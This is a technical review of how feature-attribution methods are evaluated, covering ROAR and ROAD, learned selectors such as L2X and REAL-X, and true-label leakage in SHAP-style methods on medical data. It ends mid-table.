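An attribution method that finds the object will usually produce a mask related to the class. Rong and colleagues therefore keep the mask unchanged and make it harder to see in the altered image. They fill in the missing pixels with noisy linear imputation, which estimates each one as a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four neighbours that share a side with the pixel get a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones get 1/12 each. If the side neighbours have values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the diagonal ones 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the estimate is 3.0/6 + 2.4/12 = 0.70.

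When neighbouring pixels are both missing, each one's equation contains the other as an unknown, so the method solves all the equations together. The last step adds a little random noise to the estimates, because otherwise a network could learn to spot pixels that are exact weighted averages of their neighbours.

Rong and colleagues tested the fill by ranking eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 under both removal orders, with and without retraining. The table gives the rank correlation for each pair of rankings.

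| Rankings compared | Average-colour fill | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, retrained networks | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, original network | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retrained and original networks, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retrained and original networks, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with the average colour, Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad ranked worst of the four Integrated Gradients variants in one removal order and best in the other, as expected if the mask leaks class information. With noisy linear imputation, it ranked best in both orders.

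The last two rows led Rong and colleagues to drop the retraining. Their procedure, Remove and Debias (ROAD), ranks the pixels of each test image, removes a growing share of them, fills the gaps with noisy linear imputation and measures the original network's accuracy on the resulting images. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR on the same hardware. The reviewer's objection to ROAR does not apply to ROAD, because ROAD tests the network that the attribution is supposed to explain.

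Testing without retraining is still a deletion test, however, and the altered images are still unfamiliar to the network. With half of the pixels removed according to Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, the original network scored 45.6% and a retrained one 67.5%. Tests with and without retraining agree much better on the ranking of methods than on how much information a removal destroys.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from hiding the mask. Rong and colleagues tried a generative network as a third fill, and it hid the mask even better than noisy linear imputation. If leakage were the main cause of the disagreement between the two removal orders, this fill should have brought them closer together, but the correlation between them was 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. The generative network sometimes added new details, such as patterns on a dog's coat, which may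 have introduced a different distortion. Rong and colleagues suggest only that leakage might account for a major share of the inconsistency, which seems appropriately cautious.

### Consistency on other datasets

On the larger photographs of Food-101, ROAD's two removal orders no longer agreed. Their correlation was −0.03, lower than the 0.32 obtained from the original network with an average-colour fill. Retrained and unretrained rankings still agreed well, at 0.81 in both orders. Rong and colleagues note that many of the accuracy curves on this dataset lie close together, so small differences can change the ranking. They also argue that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since one method might be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. That argument is reasonable, but it weakens the case for treating agreement as evidence that a metric works. The 2025 survey *Explainable artificial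 intelligence (XAI)* also describes ROAD's results as inconsistent across models, datasets and training epochs.

Recent papers that use ROAD do not always account for this. *H-Sets* (2026) removes pixels only in the most-relevant-first order because the original paper found the same results for both orders, but the results differed on Food-101. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) reports both orders on satellite images of burn scars and cautions that ROAD does not remove every effect of unfamiliar inputs. The ranking of its nine attribution methods was the same for both orders, although the differences between several methods were smaller than the reported variability.

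*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds ROAD to the usual insertion and deletion tests as a "leakage-aware" check. The leakage that Rong and colleagues measured requires a network that has trained on masked images and learned to predict the class from the masks. An ordinary classifier has not had this training, but it can still mistake the outline of a filled region for an object, as Petsiuk and colleagues feared with their balloon-like ovals. The mask-only accuracy of almost 80% does not measure how often this happens.

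### Smooth maps and scattered pixels

Another reviewer asked in 2019 whether ROAR favours coarse attribution maps over detailed ones. Song and colleagues tested this for both ROAR and ROAD in the 2026 workshop version of their paper. They either blurred finished attribution maps or replaced each value with the highest value nearby. Neither operation uses the model or the image, so neither can add information about the model. They made 81 comparisons for each operation and metric, across three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Using the highest nearby value improved them in 74 and 76, respectively.

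Some of the improvements in these counts are very small. Blurring adds no information, but it might make a noisy ranking more accurate by averaging out random errors, so a better score after blurring does not prove that the metric is wrong. Another experiment by Song and colleagues avoids this problem by using masks that contain no information about the model. They removed half of each bird photograph, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. Retrained networks scored 71.0% with scattered pixels removed and 28.2% with a rectangle removed. Neighbouring pixels are so similar that a network loses little when scattered ones are removed, whereas a rectangle can cover the whole bird.

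This experiment used ROAR, but ROAD probably has the same weakness, because noisy linear imputation can rebuild scattered pixels from their neighbours but not the middle of a large block. The effect may also explain part of the original ROAR results, in which the two best-scoring methods removed whole objects and the lower-scoring ones removed scattered pixels. Song and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of each map's smoothness alongside its score.

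A simple correction for smoothness may not work, because the bias does not always run in the same direction. When Zheng and colleagues added noise to Grad-CAM heatmaps on CIFAR-100, ROAR almost always ranked the noisier versions higher if it removed the most relevant pixels first (correlation 0.99, where −1 is ideal). If it removed the least relevant pixels first, it ranked all the versions correctly. Mask leakage would produce this pattern if the cleaner heatmaps traced the objects more closely. But the ordinary removal test, without retraining, showed a similar difference between the two removal orders, so there may be another cause. Zheng and colleagues did not test ROAD.

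Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, identify another weakness, which comes from removing whole pixels. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in the first pixel and by 2 in the second, and either difference is enough to tell them apart. One attribution gives the pixels scores of 1 and 2, and another gives them 2 and 1. Accuracy falls only after both pixels are gone, so the two attributions get the same result. Park and colleagues instead shift each image gradually in the direction opposite to its attribution, use a generative model to make the result look natural, and retrain. Their method still requires retraining and is still open to the objection that the new network is not the original one. It can also be applied to tabular data, where noisy linear imputation makes no sense because adjacent columns need not resemble each other.

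### Masks that do not depend on the attribution

The leak disappears if the attribution doesn't determine which pixels are removed. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divide images into patches and fine-tune the classifier on a training set in which half of the images have one randomly chosen patch blanked out. The choice is unrelated to the class, so mask information is zero. For each test image, they delete each patch in turn, record how much the raw score for the class falls, and compare the ranking of patches by this drop with their ranking by total attribution.

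For example, if deleting four patches lowers the score by 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.1, and their attributions sum to 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.0, only the middle two are out of order and the rank correlation is 0.8. The test uses the same deletions and the same network for every attribution method, so the shape of a method's mask cannot affect its result. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours and raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.12% to 76.92%.

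The test ignores detail within a patch. Like comprehensiveness, it can miss redundant evidence, and like F-Fidelity, it tests attributions on a fine-tuned network instead of the original. Its results can also differ from ROAR's on basic questions, such as whether to keep the sign of the scores. Across 23 attribution methods, Hesse and colleagues found that raw scores often did better than absolute values, whereas Hooker and colleagues had found that discarding the sign improved every plain method they tried.

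## Selectors trained together with the model that scores them: L2X, INVASE and EVAL-X

In a ROAR test, the masks leak the class by accident, because the attribution method was not designed for the network that later trains on them. A learned selector, by contrast, trains together with the network that predicts from its selections, and this training rewards accuracy even when it comes from leakage.

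Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced a selector called L2X to explain a model that has already finished training. For each input, the selector picks a fixed number of features, such as ten words of a film review. A second network, the predictor, receives only those features and tries to reproduce the model's output. INVASE, from Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), lets the number of features vary but subtracts a penalty for each one. In both methods, the two networks train together to maximise the average of

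log q(y | selected features) − λ × (number of selected features)

Here q is the predictor's probability for the target y, which can be the real label or the explained model's output, and λ is the penalty per feature. L2X needs no penalty because it selects a fixed number of features. After training, the selector explains a new input in one pass, whereas LIME and SHAP may need to run the model thousands of times.

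### How the pair can arrive at a code

Suppose a patient's file contains two coin flips, recorded as features 1 and 2, and a blood test that shows whether the patient has disease A or disease B. The diseases are equally common. The selector reads the whole file but can pass only one feature to the predictor. It could pass on the blood test, or it could pass on feature 1 for disease A and feature 2 for disease B:

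| Disease | Coin flips 1 and 2 | Predictor receives | Predictor's answer | Chance of A, judging by the value alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | heads, tails | feature 1 = heads | A | 50% |
| A | tails, tails | feature 1 = tails | A | 50% |
| B | heads, tails | feature 2 = tails | B | 50% |
| B | tails, heads | feature 2 = heads | B | 50% |

The predictor is always right because it only needs to know which feature was selected, but a doctor who reads "heads" learns nothing. Training does not favour selecting the blood test, because both choices earn the same score. If the diagnosis required two blood tests, encoding it in the choice of a single feature would score higher than selecting both tests, because it uses fewer features.

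*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the selector in the best-scoring pair selects at most one feature per input. Selections can also encode predictions when labels are uncertain. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, so there are 307,721 ways to select two or fewer of them, and each could stand for a different set of class probabilities.

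A selector can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. Heart imaging may best predict the patient's risk of death when troponin is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be more useful when it is normal. A selector can pass on the relevant image without the troponin result, and the predictor can infer that result from the type of image it receives, so the selected features don't show the reader that troponin mattered.

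*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) had already reported signs of codes in text. It describes a selector trained on beer reviews that seems to have used some colour words for positive reviews and others for negative ones. Its predictor reached 76.4% accuracy, against 82.3% for a network that read the full reviews. The classes were unbalanced, so it is hard to say how far 76.4% is above chance.

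Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, trained a predictor on a random 10% of each beer review. It reached about 95% accuracy on its training reviews, while a predictor trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same fragments. They conclude that predictors can learn meaningless patterns even when the text was not selected to help them. But the high accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, as it would have if the predictor had learned a working code, so the predictor may have memorised its training examples.

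### EVAL-X and REAL-X

Jethani and colleagues score selections with EVAL-X, an evaluation model that never trains on the selector's masks:

1. For each training example, flip a fair coin for every feature and mask the features that come up tails.
2. Train a network to predict the label from the remaining features, with new coin flips each time.
3. Run the selector on the test inputs and mask everything it did not select.
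4. Measure the evaluation model's accuracy on these masked inputs.

The patient's file has three features, so there are eight possible masks, all equally likely. The mask that leaves only feature 1 visible is applied to one in eight training files with disease A and one in eight with disease B. The evaluation model therefore learns to give each disease a probability of 50% when it sees only feature 1. Under EVAL-X, the coin-flip code scores no better than chance, while a selector that leaves the blood test visible still scores 100%. ROAR would not detect the code, because its new network trains on the selector's own masks.

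REAL-X uses the same idea to train a selector. Each training step updates the predictor on randomly masked inputs, then updates the selector to pick features that let the predictor identify the label, with a penalty for each feature picked. The predictor never trains on the selector's masks, so it cannot learn to infer the label from which features the selector picks. As a control, Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation method and penalty but trains its two networks jointly, as L2X and INVASE do.

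Random masks do not catch every form of encoding. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, prove that an encoding explanation can outscore a non-encoding one on EVAL-X. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) constructs encoding explanations that score highly on EVAL-X.

### Results on digits, X-rays and synthetic data

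Jethani and colleagues tested the four selectors on handwritten digits and on chest X-rays labelled as normal or as showing an enlarged heart. For each method, they chose the setting that selected the fewest features while keeping the predictor's accuracy within 5% of a network given the whole image. That network scored 97.8% on digits and 78.0% on X-rays. The table gives accuracy on test images.

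| Selector | Digits, own predictor | Digits, EVAL-X | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 74.3% | 51.7% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 70.3% |

L2X selected one pixel per digit. Its predictor classified 96% of the digits correctly from that pixel, but EVAL-X's accuracy was about chance. On the X-rays, where guessing gives about 50% accuracy, EVAL-X clearly beat chance only with REAL-X's selections. BASE-X did poorly on both datasets, so REAL-X's advantage comes from training the predictor separately.

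L2X does not always learn a code, however. Jethani and colleagues got the one-pixel result partly because they chose the setting with a rule that favours the fewest features, which also favours codes. In the original L2X experiments, Chen, Song and colleagues gave the explained model only the ten words L2X selected from each film review, with the other words blanked out. The model's prediction matched its prediction on the full review 90.8% of the time. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the model 84.4% of the time. Neither the model nor the people had trained with the selector, so neither could have relied on a private code.

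EVAL-X may also overstate the leakage in some of these results. With 784 pixels, fair coin flips almost always leave between 350 and 434 visible, so the evaluation model is not trained on very small selections, and they are out-of-distribution inputs for it. INVASE's result on digits suggests that this lowers EVAL-X's accuracy. Jethani and colleagues observed that INVASE selected mostly the same pixels for every digit, and a constant selection cannot encode the label. INVASE's predictor classified the digits from those pixels with 93.1% accuracy, so an ideal evaluation model should have come close to that, but EVAL-X reached only 50.3%. Unless the small differences between INVASE's masks carried a lot of information, much of the drop must come from weaknesses in the evaluation model.

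The synthetic experiments used 11 random features, and the last one determined which of the others affected the label. Across three datasets, REAL-X selected this last feature for every input, while L2X selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs and INVASE for 38% to 47%. REAL-X selected more irrelevant features than INVASE but fewer than L2X. On the first dataset, irrelevant features made up 10.7% of REAL-X's selections, 1.3% of INVASE's and 22.0% of L2X's.

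EVAL-X did not reliably show when a selector had left out the crucial feature. On the first dataset, INVASE's AUROC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) fell from 0.803 with its own predictor to 0.740 with EVAL-X. L2X's AUROC fell only from 0.752 to 0.742, although L2X left out the crucial feature for about three quarters of the inputs.

With 11 features there are only 2,048 possible selections, so Jethani and colleagues could train a separate model for each one and compare the results with EVAL-X. The AUROC from EVAL-X was at most 0.027 lower than that from the separate models, and REAL-X ranked first under both methods. This is good evidence that EVAL-X works for short lists of features, but little evidence that it works for images, where the evaluation model can be trained on only a tiny fraction of the possible masks.

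Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 chest X-rays, according to whether the selected regions gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. REAL-X trains its predictor in the same way as EVAL-X, so it has an advantage when the methods are scored with EVAL-X. The radiologists' rankings measure plausibility, but they are a useful independent check on those scores.

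### Predicting the label or explaining the model

EVAL-X learns to predict the real label, so its score depends on how much a selection reveals about that label, though a particular model may have used other features. Suppose a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, as in the example from Petsiuk and colleagues. A faithful highlight marks the road, but EVAL-X gives a higher score to a highlight of the car, which the classifier ignored, because the car is better evidence for the label. If the classifier sees an empty road and wrongly answers "car", the faithful highlight scores even worse, because it points to the wrong label.

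Even the single pixel that L2X selects is faithful in a narrow sense, since the predictor received no other input. It misleads people because they assume the predictor used the pixel's value, when it used the pixel's position.

One reply is to train the evaluation model on the explained model's outputs instead of the real labels, as Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues did in *FastSHAP* (2021). Their evaluation model sees randomly masked inputs and learns to match the output that the original model gave for the full input. With ideal training, its output for a set of visible features is

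v(S) = average of f(x′) over all inputs x′ that share the visible values

where f is the original model and S is the set of visible features. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) trains a similar model with a different loss function. *FastSHAP* also draws very small and very large selections much more often than fair coin flips would. On a 784-pixel image, about 7% of its masks would leave exactly one pixel visible, which should make scores for small selections more reliable.

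Training the predictor to match the explained model's outputs prevents codes only if the masks are also random. The predictor in L2X does learn to match the model, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, but it can still learn a code because it trains on the selector's masks.

Even with random masks, the evaluation model can give credit to features that the original model does not use. Suppose the road classifier outputs 1 when there is a road and 0 otherwise, and 95% of photographs with cars also contain a road. Given only the car, the evaluation model will output 0.95, because the hidden part of the image probably contains a road. Given only the road, it will output 1. Highlighting the road, which is the faithful explanation, therefore scores only slightly higher than highlighting the car, and the two would score the same if every car were on a road.

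### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who use Shapley values, which also require a rule for handling missing features, disagree about the same problem. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) compares two such rules. The observational rule fills in the missing features with values that tend to occur alongside the visible ones, as the ideal evaluation model in *FastSHAP* does. The interventional rule draws the missing values without regard to the visible ones.

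If half of all photographs contain a road, the road classifier's average output is 0.5. Revealing the car raises this to 0.95 under the observational rule but leaves it at 0.5 under the interventional rule, where the car therefore gets no credit. But the interventional rule produces out-of-distribution images, such as cars in the sky or on the sea.

Supporters of the interventional rule argue that a feature the model never uses should get a score of zero. Chen, Janizek and colleagues show how the observational rule violates this. They trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The observational rule gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use, because it correlates with the model's inputs.

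This can help detect discrimination. A lender might remove a sensitive feature from its model but keep other features that predict it. The interventional rule would score the removed feature zero, while the observational rule could reveal the model's indirect dependence on it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude that the right rule depends on the purpose. Applicants who are refused a loan want to know what would change the lender's decision, so their explanation should be true to the model. To test this, they trained a model on loan data and set each applicant's features to their average values one at a time, in the order given by each rule. The interventional order lowered the predicted risk of default much more. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional score of a feature equals its weight times its distance from the average, which is how much the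 output changes when the feature is set to the average.

Biologists looking for genes that affect a drug response care more about the data than about any particular model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They fitted a linear model that tends to put weight on one gene from each correlated group and none on the rest. The observational rule found more of the 40 genes than the interventional rule, because it shares credit among correlated genes. But the interventional rule did about as well when they switched to a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, whereas the observational calculation took six hours.

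*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the choice between the rules remains controversial. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that draws missing values as the interventional rule does but discards unrealistic combinations. This avoids testing the model on images of cars in the sky. But if every realistic photograph of a car contains a road, every car image the method keeps will contain one too, and the car will again get credit for an output that depends only on the road.

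## Methods told the correct label: SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM on medical data

SHAP explains one class at a time, whichever rule it uses for missing features. If a model gives a scan a 60% chance of being benign and a 40% chance of being malignant, SHAP produces one list of scores for "benign" and another for "malignant", and the user has to choose between them. A researcher whose test scans have known diagnoses may choose the list for the correct diagnosis. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that this choice can leak the correct label into the explanation and inflate the explanation's evaluation score.

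An attribution method is class-dependent if its scores for the same input can change with the class the user selects. LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad are all class-dependent. So are FastSHAP, a network that learns to output SHAP scores in one pass, and SHAP-S, which computes SHAP scores from an evaluation model instead of filling in the missing features. A class-independent method, such as REAL-X, computes its scores from the input alone.

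### Two coins

Suppose an input consists of two fair coin flips, x1 and x2, each 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The label y is 1 with probability (x1 + x2)/2, so two heads always give label 1, two tails always give label 0, and one of each gives label 1 half the time. Someone who sees only one coin should put the probability of label 1 at 75% if it shows heads and 25% if it shows tails.

Now suppose an attribution method receives the correct label and keeps the one coin that favours that label. The four cases below are equally likely, and the percentages are the probabilities that an ideal evaluation model gives to the correct label.

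| Coins | Correct label | Probability from both coins | Coin kept | Probability from that coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 1 | 100% | heads | 75% |
| Two tails | 0 | 100% | tails | 75% |
| One of each | 1 | 50% | heads | 75% |
| One of each | 0 | 50% | tails | 75% |

The average log-likelihood is ln 0.75 = −0.288 given only the selected coin and ½ ln 1 + ½ ln 0.5 = −0.347 given both, so less input seems to predict the label better. The accuracies are even further apart, because the evaluation model is always right given the selected coin, while no model can exceed 75% accuracy given both.

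SHAP behaves this way. When the coins differ, its scores for label 1 are +0.25 for the heads and −0.25 for the tails, and its scores for label 0 have the opposite signs, so the top-scoring coin is always the one that favours the selected label. Jethani and colleagues state in Lemma 1 that, for some data and some class-dependent method with access to the correct label, part of the input gets a higher average log-likelihood than the whole. In their clinical example, a discharge summary might imply a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital, but if the highlight leaves out the word "denies" from "pt denies chest pain", the chance may appear to be 80%.

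True-label leakage differs from encoding in the source of its information. A selector that encodes the label conveys information computed from the input. When the two coins differ, the input contains no information about which label is correct, so the person who ran the test must have supplied that information to the method.

The obvious fix is to give the method the model's predicted label instead of the correct one. Suppose the model predicts 1 whenever the coins differ. The method then always keeps the heads in those cases, and the evaluation model gives label 1 a probability of 75%, although that label is correct in only half of them. The average log-likelihood falls to −0.562, which is the same as always showing the first coin and lower than the −0.347 from showing both.

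Under Lemma 2, no class-independent method can score higher than the full input on average, because processing an input cannot add information about the correct label. Using the predicted label doesn't add any either, since the model computes it from the input. Encoding can therefore make a small selection score as well as the full input, but not better.

However, the average hides errors on individual inputs. Whenever the coins differ, the highlight makes a 50% case look like a 75% case. By Lemma 3, a method that explains the predicted class can, for some inputs, make that class look more likely than it is. Jethani and colleagues imagine a doctor who starts a shift with no time to read a patient's full notes, which imply a 52% risk of death. If the highlights show only passages that support the prediction, the doctor misses contrary passages that might have changed the patient's care.

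Both problems come from hiding the features with negative scores. With two classes, SHAP's scores for one class are those for the other with the signs reversed, so ranking features by absolute score would highlight the same features for either label. That would stop the leak in the coin example, where the two coins would tie. It would not always stop the leak with more than two classes, because a feature can matter a lot for one class and little for another.

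### Inclusion curves and iAUC

Jethani and colleagues score attributions with an inclusion curve, which resembles the insertion curve of Petsiuk and colleagues. For each test input, they keep the top n% of features, mask the rest and record the evaluation model's log-likelihood. The average over all test inputs is one point on the curve. The area under the inclusion curve, or iAUC, is the curve's average height as n goes from 0 to 100:

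iAUC = average over n and over test inputs (x, y) of log p(y | top n% of x)

A score closer to zero is better. In the experiments, the curve was measured at 13 values of n and the points were joined with straight lines.

In the coin example, when the method is given the correct label, its curve has heights of −0.693 with no coins, −0.288 with one and −0.347 with both, for an iAUC of −0.404. When it is given the predicted label instead, the height with one coin falls to −0.562 and the iAUC to −0.541. Access to the correct label therefore raises the score by 0.137, although the method is no better at finding informative features.

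A method without the correct label can still aim for a high iAUC. For a given input, the best it can do is consider every possible label in proportion to its probability. The expected loss from hiding features is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the prediction from the full input x and the prediction from the visible features x_S:

D(full ‖ visible) = Σ_y p(y | x) × log [p(y | x) / p(y | x_S)]

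The divergence is zero when the visible features give every label the same probability as the full input does, and it grows as the two predictions differ more. Jethani and colleagues prove that, with an ideal evaluation model and no access to the correct labels, the ranking with the highest iAUC minimizes this divergence averaged over all values of n. They call a method distribution-aware if it is class-independent and favors explanations that change the distribution over labels as little as possible. REAL-X meets this definition, as do two methods they introduce.

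### SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL

SHAP-KL computes Shapley values, as SHAP does, but changes the quantity that the features share out. SHAP values a set of features by the probability of one class. SHAP-KL uses

v(S) = −D(full ‖ visible)

so a set of features is worth more if it preserves the whole distribution. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, interpret the divergence as a number of wasted bits. It is the average extra length of a message about the label if the sender designs the code for the reduced prediction when the full prediction is the right one.

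When both coins are heads, the full prediction gives label 1 a probability of 100%. The divergence from that prediction is 1 bit with no coins visible, 0.415 bits with one and zero with both. Revealing the first coin therefore reduces the divergence by 0.585 bits, and revealing the second reduces it by 0.415. SHAP-KL averages these reductions over the two possible orders, so each coin scores 0.5 bits and the scores add up to 1 bit. Watson and colleagues prove that the scores always add up to the divergence between the full prediction and the prediction with no features.

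When the coins differ, the full prediction is 50%, the same as with no coins visible. This property then means the scores must add up to zero, and by symmetry each coin gets zero. SHAP-KL favours neither label, as its designers intended, but it gives two coins that cancel each other out the same scores as two irrelevant ones. A reader who saw both of SHAP's scores, +0.25 and −0.25, would see the conflict. SHAP-KL also does not show which label a feature supports, since each coin gets 0.5 bits whether both are heads or both are tails.

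Watson and colleagues contrast SHAP-KL with LossSHAP, which explains a model's error on an input by measuring how each feature affects the log-probability of the correct label. LossSHAP needs that label to run, so a highlight made from its top features could leak the label in the same way. SHAP-KL avoids this problem by averaging over all possible labels.

Exact Shapley values require a calculation for every subset of features, so SHAP-KL estimates them from a sample of subsets. FastSHAP-KL instead trains a network to output the scores directly. On 2,500 retinal images, SHAP-KL took about 106 hours, while FastSHAP-KL took half a minute after about 49 hours of training.

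Neither method maximises iAUC. A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all subsets, while iAUC depends only on the nested subsets that the ranking produces. Jethani and colleagues also point out that one ranking cannot be best at every subset size. For example, two features may predict the label perfectly together but poorly on their own, while a third predicts it almost perfectly alone. The third is then the best single feature, but the other two are the best pair. The top k features in a list are therefore not necessarily the k most predictive ones.

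Jethani and colleagues left more direct optimisation of such metrics to later research. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises insertion and deletion curves more directly, explicitly assuming that faithfulness as these curves define it is desirable.

### Results on heart traces, retinal images and discharge notes

The experiments used three medical datasets:

- Heart traces: 21,430 ten-second electrocardiograms. The model detected right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical wiring, which was present in 7.75% of them. Each feature was a segment of 0.08 seconds.
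- Retinal images: 88,702 photographs of the back of the eye. The model chose among five grades, from no disease to severe damage from diabetes. Each feature was a patch of 32 by 32 pixels.
- Discharge notes: 5,926 hospital summaries, half of them from patients who returned within 30 days. The model predicted which patients would return. Each feature was a token, which is a word or part of a word.

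Jethani and colleagues tested the seven class-dependent methods named above and three distribution-aware ones, REAL-X, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL. They left Grad-CAM out of the test on notes because it needs a convolutional network, and REAL-X because it failed to train there with any of five settings.

When the class-dependent methods received the correct label, many of their inclusion curves rose above the full-input line on all three datasets. In those cases, the evaluation model assigned the correct labels a higher average log-likelihood when given only the top-ranked features than when given the complete trace, image or note, as in the coin example.

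The table shows the iAUC scores after Jethani and colleagues switched the class-dependent methods to the predicted class.

| Method | Type | Heart traces | Retinal images | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP-KL | distribution-aware | −0.075 | **−1.400** | −0.634 |
| REAL-X | distribution-aware | **−0.068** | −1.879 | – |
| SHAP-KL | distribution-aware | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP | class-dependent | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
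| Grad-CAM | class-dependent | −0.069 | −1.988 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | class-dependent | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| LIME | class-dependent | −0.095 | −1.594 | **−0.614** |
| SHAP | class-dependent | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| SHAP-S | class-dependent | −0.095 | −1.623 | **−0.614** |
| SmoothGrad | class-dependent | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |

Distribution-aware methods score best on heart traces (REAL-X) and retinal images (FastSHAP-KL), while LIME and SHAP-S tie for the best score on discharge notes. Two of these leads mean little. On heart traces, REAL-X beats Grad-CAM by only 0.001, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. On the notes, all eight methods score within 0.021 of each other, and the intervals for LIME and SHAP-KL overlap. FastSHAP-KL has a clearer lead on retinal images, but REAL-X, which is also distribution-aware, comes second to last there.

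Comparing each distribution-aware method with its closest class-dependent counterpart is more informative, because they differ mainly in how they value a set of features. SHAP-KL outperformed SHAP-S and FastSHAP-KL outperformed FastSHAP on both heart traces and retinal images, but both KL methods did slightly worse on the notes. On CIFAR-10, SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S −1.461. Preserving the whole distribution therefore seems to help when there is no correct label to exploit, though not on every dataset.

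Jethani and colleagues recommend distribution-aware methods to anyone who would otherwise give an attribution method the correct label. For users who have only the predicted label, they favour neither type and suggest drawing an inclusion curve for each candidate method. A method may be good enough for the user's purpose if, for example, its top 10% of features account for 90% of the model's accuracy.

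### Leakage or estimation error

Lemmas 1 and 2 assume an ideal evaluation model. A real model may perform better on some reduced inputs than on full ones, so its curve could rise above the full-input line without any leakage. Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that the curves of the class-dependent methods alone cannot show whether leakage caused such a rise.

Jethani and colleagues therefore use the distribution-aware methods to gauge estimation error. Lemma 2 rules out label leakage for SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, so any rise above the line must come from estimation error. Their curves generally stayed below the line, though FastSHAP-KL rose slightly above it on retinal images, as did SHAP-KL on discharge notes. The curves for SHAP-S and FastSHAP, which were given the correct label, rose further above it. Jethani and colleagues conclude that leakage caused most of the excess.

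That comparison is sensible, but it may underestimate the estimation error. This error varies between subsets of features, and the methods select different subsets. SHAP-KL also looks for subsets whose predictions match the evaluation model's own prediction from the full input, which tends to keep its curve near the line even if that prediction is wrong. A closer control would be to run SHAP-S and FastSHAP with the predicted label and compare the curves with those for the correct label. The selection rule would be the same in both runs, and Lemma 2 also rules out leakage for the predicted label.

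Jethani and colleagues checked the evaluation models on full inputs and found AUROCs almost identical to those of the original models: 0.997 for both on heart traces, 0.951 against 0.947 on retinal images, and 0.774 against 0.775 on discharge notes. But AUROC depends only on how a model ranks cases, so a model with a high AUROC can still be overconfident about every patient. This matters for iAUC, which depends on the probabilities themselves.

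In the full collection of retinal images, 73.5% were normal, but the test set for explanations had equal numbers of all five grades, so 80% of its images showed disease. The evaluation model apparently trained on the original mix, so it would tend to underestimate disease in the test set. An attribution that kept damaged patches and dropped healthy ones would raise the estimate, and the score could exceed the full-image line without any leakage. Lemma 2 does not rule this out, because it assumes that the test cases come from the population the probabilities describe.

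The retinal scores are also low in absolute terms. A model that ignored the image and gave each of the five grades a probability of 20% would score ln 0.2 = −1.609 at every point of the curve, and five of the ten methods scored worse than that. Puli and colleagues, whose team includes Ranganath, later cited the retinal experiment as a case where estimation error made reduced inputs score higher than the full input. The coin example proves that true-label leakage can occur, and the curves on the other datasets are consistent with it, but the retinal curves are weak evidence of how large it is.

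### Class information in deletion tests

A method can also benefit from knowing the class in an ordinary deletion test, which doesn't require the correct label. A heatmap for the tested class is made to explain the quantity that the test measures, while a map of the network's attention weights isn't specific to any class.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured the difference on breast MRI scans. Their model classified scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, with 57% accuracy on 116 test scans. They made a class-free version of each gradient-based method by averaging its maps over the three classes. They then removed patches by blocking the model's attention to them and measured the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better.

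| Method | Map for one class | Map averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
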